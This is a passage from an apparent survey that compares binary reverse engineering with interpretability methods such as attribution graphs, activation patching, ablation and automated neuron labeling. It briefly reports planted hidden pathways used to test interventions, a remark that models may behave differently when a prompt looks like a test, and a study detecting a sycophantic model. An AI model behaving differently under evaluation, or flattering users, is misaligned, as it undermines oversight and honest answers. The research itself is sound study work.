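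They also tested how well circuits match the full model on inputs that nobody tried. They searched for circuits in four small image classifiers using two methods. The usual method compares the circuit's outputs with the model's on sample images. The other uses a verifier, a program that bounds how far the two outputs can differ over a whole range of inputs, much as value-set analysis bounds the values in a register. Circuits found with the usual method agreed with the model on all slightly altered versions of the images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. Circuits found with the verifier always agreed, and they needed at most about three extra components.

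On one set of photographs, the certified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary search. Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, so the evidence for circuits in those models still comes from sampled inputs.

### Attribution graphs

ACDC looks for one circuit for a whole task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of its method, instead draw a separate attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes are mostly features, which is what they call the latents of a transcoder, and the arrows show how strongly each feature affected later ones. They build a graph in four steps:

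1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed, and do the same for the factors that rescale the stream. They add error terms so that the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly.
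3. They compute the direct effect of each active feature on each later feature and on the output.
4. They remove nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention weights makes the third step simple, because everything between two features is then linear. The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

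where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the weights along all direct paths between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

For the fourth step, they need to count influence that passes through other nodes. They make all the strengths positive and scale them so that the arrows into each node sum to 1. If *N* is the resulting matrix, then *N*² gives the influence along two-step paths, *N*³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

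$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behavior. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features by hand before trying to read the graphs.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, while parallel paths estimate the sum's approximate size. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. 9 + 9 ends in 8, which suggests that the model added the 9 to itself. But suppressing the 9 produced 91, and 6 + 6 would have ended in 2. The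 graph showed which digit would change, but not what it would change to.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. With its attention running normally and no error terms, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. All the test prompts were ones that the original got right without being very confident. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers altered activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

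Cross-layer features also simplify some of the graphs too much. For a prompt that gives "Zagreb: Croatia" and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges them, much as a decompiler merges a series of instructions that only copy a value. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn, which the longer graph shows.

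Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs on open models. With the library, *circuit-tracer*, users can also set features to new values and see whether the output changes as the graph suggests.

### What the graphs leave out

The method fixes the attention weights, which removes the closest thing a dense model has to control flow within a single pass. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after that option's letter, but not to anything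 that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

Graphs of active features leave out inactive ones, so they have the same limitation as the slice for a price of 20. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

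The error terms can also hide a mechanism. When a model refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused.

Even a single neuron can have different graphs for different inputs. Take this one, whose inputs are each 0 or 1:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum before ReLU | *h* | What a graph of active units shows |
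|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Both inputs contribute 1, and the constant contributes −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

On (1, 1), removing either input reduces the output to 0, so both are necessary. On (1, 0), *h* is 0 because $x_2$ is missing, but the graph doesn't show this because nothing flows through the neuron and it drops out. A backward slice of the same formula in a program would include both inputs, which would be correct in all four cases.

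The graph for (1, 1) doesn't reveal the formula either. A unit that computed $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ without the ReLU would have the same three contributions and the same output. The two units differ on (0, 0), where the one with the ReLU gives 0 and the one without it gives −1.

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs for their own parameter subcomponents and regard them as a useful picture of where information goes. They argue, however, that a full explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run, essentially equivalent to the one in the network. An attribution graph records how strongly one node affected another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Decompiled code can meet the standard of a runnable algorithm, since an analyst can compile it and compare its behavior with the original's.

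Gradients can also underestimate a source's effect when an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one token. A small change to the source then has hardly any effect, but removing it entirely might have a large effect.

Collecting graphs for many inputs may not solve the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate set of parameters for every input, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Each set would fit perfectly, but together they would form a lookup table that didn't explain how the model works. They rule this out by requiring mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the pieces for two inputs can be combined and still work for both. The two circuits in the XOR example would fail this test because each is correct by itself, but $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_4$ together always output 0.

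Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict this requirement should be. If it is too strict, a search can exploit slight noise in unused parts of the network to reject explanations that most people would accept.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find the best circuit in a network made of ReLU layers. Their local problem is to decide whether the network has a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Their global problem is to decide whether a single circuit of that size does so on every possible input.

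They proved that both problems are NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve either problem in time that grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no algorithm that fast is known. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

One of their proofs starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of people includes a clique of *k* people who all know one another. They turn the group into a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two extra units. The network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 units exactly when the clique exists. For *k* = 3, that is three units for pairs, three for people and the two extra units, or eight in total. Anyone who could find the smallest circuits quickly could therefore find cliques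 quickly.

The search remains hard even when it is limited to small circuits. Trying every set of eight units in a network of *n* units takes roughly *n*^8 attempts. Under another standard assumption, the exponent must grow with the size of the circuit, whatever method is used. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, and fast algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of its size.

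These are worst-case results. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that use such regularities or restrict the architecture. Their theorems on approximation do not exclude, for example, a fast algorithm that always finds a circuit at most ten times as large as necessary. In the local problem, a circuit is hard to find, but checking a proposed one takes only a single run. Checking a circuit on every possible input is harder.

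Researchers can also settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest. Hadad and colleagues describe a method from a later paper by Adolfi's group that finds a circuit with at least one indispensable part. It puts all the parts in order and uses binary search to find a point where the first *m* parts are enough but the first *m* − 1 are not. With 32,000 connections this takes about 15 tests. The circuit may be much larger than necessary, because the method shows only that its last part is indispensable.

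No algorithm can find the exact destinations of every indirect jump, however long it runs, so reverse engineers face a stricter theoretical limit than researchers looking for the smallest circuit, which a slow search could in principle find. Disassemblers are still useful because compilers build jump tables in a few standard ways, which toolmakers can learn by studying the compilers. Researchers who want similar shortcuts for circuits will have to find the regularities in trained networks themselves.

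## Debuggers, hooks and patching

An analyst who can't work out where an indirect jump leads can run the program and look. The answer holds only for that run, but the analyst can change something and run the program again. Of the 16 reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed, 12 used a debugger for such experiments. Thirteen wanted to know a variable's value at a certain point, and nine wanted to know whether user input reached an unsafe function.

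Researchers can run the same kinds of experiment on a neural network, often more easily, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Watching a program run

To set a breakpoint on a desktop processor, a debugger usually saves the first byte of the chosen instruction and replaces it with CC, a one-byte instruction that interrupts the program and hands control to the debugger. If an analyst sets a breakpoint on the comparison in the 24-byte string function and calls the function on the word "cat", the program stops four times, with −1, 0, 1 and 2 in rax, before the function returns 3. The analyst can see that rax is a counter without working through the instructions.

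Other tools answer different questions:

- A watchpoint pauses the program when the value at a chosen memory address changes. It shows which instruction changed the value.
- A function hook diverts calls to the analyst's own code, usually by overwriting the start of the function with a jump. It shows what goes into the function and what comes out, and it can change either.
- Instruction-level instrumentation copies each block of code just before it runs and adds extra instructions to the copy. It can count or record anything the program does, but the program runs much more slowly.
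- Taint tracking marks the bytes of an input, then marks every value that the program computes from a marked value. It shows whether the input reaches a sensitive place, such as the address of a jump.
- Record-and-replay saves everything that reaches the program from outside, including file contents, clock readings and the order in which its threads ran. The analyst can then repeat a run exactly and work back from a crash to its cause.

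Taint tracking can miss an influence that passes through a branch. In the shop program, the price determines whether line 4 sets the fee to 0, but the program doesn't compute that 0 from the price, so a simple tracker leaves the fee unmarked.

### Changing memory and changing code

If the analyst pauses the string function and overwrites the "a" in "cat" with a zero, the function returns 1. The change affects only that string in that run. But if the analyst replaces the jump `75 f5` with `90 90`, two instructions that do nothing, the loop never repeats, and the function returns 0 for every string until somebody restores the code.

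Both kinds of change are common. Seven participants in the study by Votipka and colleagues changed values in a program's environment while the program ran, and five patched the binary. One was analyzing malware that checked whether it was running in a debugger, so he changed the check so that it never detected one.

Most experiments on networks change activations, the counterpart of memory, rather than parameters. Researchers do this by attaching hooks to the network's layers. In PyTorch, a popular library for building networks, a hook is a function that receives a layer's output each time the layer runs. It can save the output (called caching the activation) or pass different numbers to the next layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes an even closer match to a software hook, in which the experiment temporarily replaces the attention layer's code so that chosen heads spread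 their attention evenly over all the tokens they can attend to.

| In a program | In a network | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint or logging hook | Caching an activation | What value is here on this input? |
| Recording every instruction | Caching every activation | What did the whole run compute? |
| Overwriting a value with one from another run | Activation patching | Does this value account for the difference between two inputs? |
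| Making a function return a constant | Ablation, which sets an activation to zero or its average | Does the behavior need this part? |
| Raising or lowering a value during a run | Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations | What does more or less of this do? |
| Patching the binary | Editing weights | What happens on every input if this part changes? |

Watchpoints and taint tracking are less useful in networks. Every layer changes the residual stream, so a watchpoint on the stream would trigger at every layer. Taint from one token would spread to nearly everything computed after it, for the same reason that a backward slice contains almost the whole model.

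Small weight edits can have large effects. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarizes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's score on a math test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Patching activations and patching weights can also identify different parts of a network. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a specialized version. Copying activations from the specialized model into the base model shows where the relevant information takes effect during a run, but that part may only collect or route the information. Copying weights instead is meant to find the part where the information originates.

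### Full access to every value

Dynamic analysis is among the practices that transfer best, because researchers can read, set and replay every value in a network. They can cache all the activations in a single run. To repeat a run, they need only the parameters, the input tokens and any random choices made while generating text. Networks also have no equivalent of malware that detects debuggers, although a model may behave differently if its prompt looks like a test.

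Exact replay requires the same hardware and software, or saved activations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) reran one of their experiments with the same code on a different graphics processor, and some scores changed by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their analysis included steps, such as training a search, whose results could vary with the hardware.

Setting values is also safer in a network than in a program, which may crash if an analyst overwrites an address with a random number. Any number is a legal activation, so the network will still produce an output. But without a crash, the researcher may not notice that the experiment has gone wrong.

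### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and cache its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run.

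They recommend measuring the output by the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, and the difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the normalized patching effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Restoring one activation has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Several layers in a row may carry the same information and each have an effect of 0.75, so the effect doesn't measure a part's share of the computation.

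The result depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching can only find parts that treat the two prompts differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several alternatives to the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in "The Louvre" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while an Italian translation finds those that represent the language. Neither swap would find a part that only detects that a place name should come next.

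Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its tokens' vectors instead of swapping words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. With noise, patching pointed to a cluster of MLP layers around layer 16, and the peak effect was two to five times as large as with swapped words. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model by giving it inputs unlike those it was trained on, so they recommend swapping words.

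### Patching in two directions

Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into a clean run. They call this noising, and the procedure above denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two can give opposite results. Suppose an output depends on two parts, A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

| How the output depends on A and B | Clean A in a corrupted run | Corrupted A in a clean run |
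|---|---|---|
| Needs both | No change | Behavior breaks |
| Needs either one | Behavior returns | No change |

In the top row, restoring A alone has no effect, even though the output depends on information that A carries. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, therefore claims too much when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere.

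Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect minus the denoising effect is an interaction between the patched part and the rest of the model. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output with A and B both clean, $Y_{10}$ the output with only A clean, and so on. The interaction is then

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

If the output is 1 when the behavior works and 0 otherwise, this is 1 when the model needs both parts and −1 when either is enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on completing a range of years, where the prompts differed more. Researchers who use only one direction on such a task could easily pick the wrong heads.

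### States the network never produces

A debugger can put a program into a state that it could never reach by itself. In the shop program, an analyst could set the fee to 0 for a price of 20, and the program would print a total that no customer pays. Lines 3 and 4 show that this combination can't occur in a normal run. When researchers combine activations from two runs of a neural network, they have no such lines to read, so they can't check in this way whether the network could reach the resulting state by itself.

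Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations all lie within distance 1 of the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from the first point into the second, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the natural range at a distance of about 1.41. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods pushed activations in real models away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a wrong hypothesis.

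Liu and Chen tested how well researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By turning the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

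The patched activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether a success relied on a planted pathway. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out these successes, while guessing would score 0.5. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This measure allows for activations varying more in some directions than in others. It scored between 0.28 and 0.82 in Liu and Chen's tests.

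Trained searches were especially vulnerable. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping activations along it gives the expected answer. On the same task, 81–100% of its successes went through the planted pathways when those pathways involved individual neurons behaving unusually.

Liu and Chen found that, in models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that this kind of error is rare. Their test caught 80–94% of the successes that depended on planted pathways with visibly unusual neurons, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

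### Backups and hidden interactions

Researchers have studied redundancy most closely in a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name-mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for the loss, so this result could lead researchers to underestimate the name movers. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times the summed damage from removing each head individually.

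To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the normal model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore works well only if researchers already know which part to remove first.

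Patching one part at a time can also hide interactions between parts that are not backups. Suppose head A writes a number *a*, and head B normally copies it, so *b* = *a*. Both are 0 on the clean prompt. Compare two possible formulas for the output:

$$y = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = b + a(b - a)$$

If a researcher patches A, B copies the new value, so *b* − *a* is 0. If the researcher patches B, *a* is still 0. The extra term is 0 in both cases, so the formulas give the same results. They differ only when the researcher sets both heads. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, for example, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives −1.

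Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove results of this kind and propose running the missing experiments. They change the earlier head, then compare the model's output when the later head is forced to a new value with its output when the later head is held at its clean value. They tried this on one name mover in GPT-2 Small and a head that feeds into it. Changing the earlier head typically altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, so in this case the original measurement still held after the earlier head changed. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, and a circuit with dozens of heads has many more pairs to check.

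### Later layers that compensate

If an analyst deletes an instruction, the rest of the program doesn't make up for it unless a programmer has written a fallback, which would appear in the code. In a neural network, later layers often restore part of what an ablation removes.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where this repair comes from. In GPT-2 XL, they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name. Other parts restored 0.97 of the lost logits, through three routes:

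- Some heads normally reduce the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. They eased off, which restored 0.32.
- All the remaining heads and MLP layers together contributed 0.51 more than before.
- The rest came from the final rescaling of the residual stream.

Gupta and colleagues then compared models of different sizes after removing heads worth 0.5 logits. A model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, so it ended up slightly better than before. One with 12 billion parameters remained about 0.38 logits short. On name retrieval, the only task they studied, ablation therefore understates a head's importance much less in the larger model. They saw the same trend in another family of models.

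Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not really repair. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the answer. Instead of simply deleting these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

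$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope γ was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 later parts tested, and it was negative for 52 of those 68. A negative slope means the part opposes the signal even in the undamaged model. When researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears too, which looks like compensation. The score that Gong and colleagues use doesn't distinguish such a part from a dormant backup, because it measures only how much the size of a head's effect grows.

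Layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strength, since the next layer may undo some of the push. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Changes that large make the model more likely to end up in a state it would never normally reach.

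### Nowhere to set the breakpoint

A dense network has nothing equivalent to the pop-up call in Nanda's Photoshop example, because the same layers run whether the model is refusing a request or adding two numbers. It also has no call stack, because the residual stream doesn't record which layer contributed what.

Researchers can imitate a conditional breakpoint by pausing the model whenever a certain feature is active, but they have to find the feature first. If they haven't found one, they try every component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one separately at each token of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole layers of the residual stream and moving to smaller parts only where the effect is large. This takes fewer runs but can miss parts whose effects cancel each other out.

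### Reading weights without running them

In Ahmed's own experiment, the reader had only the code. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all their weights as plain text. Claude could not run the networks or use any tools, and the prompt didn't name the dataset or the categories.

Claude was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network had been trained for only about three steps. The network's running averages start at 1 and move a tenth of the way toward new data at each step, so values near 0.729 (0.9³) suggested three steps. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, Claude also found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

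Claude was much less reliable about what the outputs meant. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found the two groups but named the categories in their usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of category pairs were wrong. It described a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos and called the network's output for trees "frog".

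Running the satellite network on a few labeled images would have exposed the mistake immediately. But the comparison is a little unfair to static reading, since few readers could follow 125,000 weights by hand, and Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. Ahmed also cites earlier work in which language models trained to read weights simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, using code for the calculations.

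In a more direct comparison from the report by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It could do so when allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which exist only while a model runs.

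## Recovering names and types, and labeling features

Claude could do the arithmetic in Ahmed's image classifiers and still mislabel the output for trees as "frog". Analysts of stripped binaries have a similar problem, because their tools can show how a program computes a value, but the file doesn't record whether that value is a price or a customer's name. Analysts can partly deduce a value's type from the instructions that use it, but they have to guess its name. Interpretability researchers do something comparable when they write a short description, or label, for a neuron or a learned feature.

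### Types as constraints

Suppose a stripped program contains these two instructions:

```
mov   rdi, [rbx+8]
call  strlen
```

The first instruction reads the eight bytes stored at the address rbx + 8 and puts them in rdi. Programmers call this dereferencing rbx at offset 8. The second calls `strlen`, the C library's function for finding a string's length.

A type inference tool turns each instruction into constraints. In these constraints, *T*(*v*) is the type of a value *v*, and *A* ≤ *B* means that a program can use a value of type *A* wherever it needs a *B*.

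1. The program uses rbx + 8 as an address, so rbx points to a block of memory with an eight-byte field at offset 8. Call this field *f*.
2. The program copies *f* into rdi, so *T*(*f*) ≤ *T*(rdi).
3. The calling convention puts a function's first input in rdi, and the documentation of `strlen` says that this input is a pointer to characters. So *T*(rdi) ≤ pointer to char.
4. Together, these give *T*(*f*) ≤ pointer to char, so *f* holds the address of a string.

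The tool uses ≤ because some functions accept several types. For example, the library function `free` releases any block of memory. If the tool used = instead, it would assign the same type to every pointer the program frees.

The constraints still allow rbx to point to either a structure, such as a customer record whose second field is a name, or an array of strings, since the second string's address would also be at offset 8. Another instruction could rule out the array of strings, such as one that reads a decimal number at offset 16.

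Many variables have too few uses for this to work. In *From Heuristics to Transformers*, a survey of type inference, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) call these orphan variables and note that a constraint solver often gives them a generic type that rules out nothing. Their example program has a structure called `Point` with two fields, `x` and `y`, but IDA Pro's decompiler shows the fields as separate variables, `v8` and `v9`, with no sign that they belong together.

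A tool may determine that rbx points to a structure but be unable to identify the structure's type. In *Beyond the Edge of Function*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) examined 163,643 programs and found 379,603 different structure types from which a program reads eight bytes at offset 8.

### Learning types and names from known programs

Li, Shang and colleagues built ByteTR, a tool that learns from examples instead of solving constraints. It follows each variable from the instruction that sets it to the instructions that use it, and represents these steps as a graph. The graph can extend into other functions, which matters because 44% of the variables in the collection pass from one function to another. A neural network then predicts the variable's type from the graph. The correct types used for training and testing come from debugging information that the developers left in the files.

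ByteTR recovers only part of the type information in the source. It identifies a variable as a structure but not which one, and it treats `bool` and `gboolean`, two names for the same type, as one. Within these limits, its average precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, is 75.84% across four processor families and four levels of compiler optimization. On ordinary desktop code, IDA Pro and Ghidra scored more than 20 points lower than ByteTR. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both now about two years old, scored about 14 and 15 points lower.

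| Processor family | Precision without optimization | Precision at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit desktop | 82.64% | 77.86% |
| 32-bit desktop | 74.13% | 70.93% |
| ARM | 85.65% | 79.94% |
| MIPS | 70.04% | 65.19% |

Precision is lower on optimized code because the compiler removes clues. Without optimization, each variable usually has its own place in memory, and the program loads the value, changes it and stores it again. An optimizing compiler keeps variables in registers, so many of these loads and stores disappear. It also reuses registers, so one register may hold an address at the start of a function and an integer at the end.

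Learned tools also do worse on code unlike their training data. DIRTY, an earlier model that predicts names and types, had a type precision of 73.61% on functions that also appeared in its training set and 50.71% on the rest. Such overlap easily happens by accident because successive versions of a program share most of their functions. In DIRTY's dataset, 65.5% of the test examples overlapped with the training set, which made the model look better than it was. New projects also define new types, whose names a model can't predict because it has never seen them.

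Researchers train models to predict names in much the same way. They compile a program with its debugging information, strip a copy, and decompile it. They match each name the decompiler invented to the original by the variable's storage location or the function's address. The model learns to predict the original names from the surrounding code. For the string-length function, its input would include `FUN_00000000`, `param_1` and a loop that stops at a zero byte. It might suggest `string_length` and `str`, because programmers often choose such names for code like this.

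Those are good names, but the originals were `text_length` and `text`, so an exact-match test would count both as wrong. The same test would give full marks to a model that correctly predicted the name `tmp`, even though that name gives the reader almost no information. Debugging information records the name a programmer chose, which doesn't always describe well what the variable does. Most studies of learned decompilation still rely on matching, and Shimane and colleagues found that few have people judge the output or test whether it helps with a later task.

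### Labels that predict activations

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the usual way to label network units automatically in 2023. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then read only the explanation and tried to predict the neuron's activations on each token of some passages, which OpenAI called simulation. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $\hat{a}_t$:

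$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Letters with bars are averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3, with the 9 on "Colorado" and the 3 on "tornado". A simulator given the label "Colorado" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.94, although the label misses the neuron's response to "tornado".

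OpenAI labeled all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 labels from the top group on new sentences and found that even these were unreliable. Neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they should, and the labels covered only half of the cases where neurons did activate. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

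The scores had not reflected this because OpenAI computed each one from ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label also covers "2001". Few random passages contain "2001", so the label can still get a perfect score.

Later methods replaced simulation with simpler, much cheaper questions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI that uses such questions and open models, costs about 150 times less than simulation. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five new scoring methods for sparse autoencoder features, which can number in the millions. The table shows four kinds of test now in use.

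| Test | What a language model does with the label | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Responses that are rare in the sample |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the unit | Imprecise labels, if the other passages are random |
| Fuzzing | Says whether marked tokens fit the label | Responses that are rare in the sample |
| Input synthesis | Writes new text to activate the unit | Anything else that activates the unit |

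Tigges and colleagues, whose neuron descriptions reached 95% on detection and repaired 73% of the damage in simulation, also tried input synthesis, in which a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label must be right about something to pass that test, but it could still be incomplete, since text about Colorado would activate the neuron in the example whether or not the label mentioned tornadoes. The team also used mode classification, which checks for incomplete labels more directly by testing whether descriptions distinguish a neuron's separate modes.

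### High scores without a label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could score on these tests without seeing the label. The website Neuronpedia stores many fuzzing tests for the features of one sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 Small. A stored test has 20 passages in which the feature is active, with marks on the tokens that activate it most strongly, and five in which it is inactive, with marks in arbitrary places. The software usually put more marks on the inactive passages, with an average of 3.6 per passage, compared with 1.9 on the active ones.

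A rule could therefore tell the two kinds of passage apart by counting marks. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, it was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the labels. On 500 new features, a version of the rule that had to infer that number scored 90.2%, and the language models scored 84.4%.

Simulation scores have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. A simulator that always picks the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.73, not far below the 0.8 that OpenAI used to select its best labels.

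The language models did not seem to be counting marks themselves, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. The labels also contain information. On passages cut at random places, a scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. But a score of 84% on the stored fuzzing tests is poor evidence for a label, because a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

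### What activates a unit and what it does

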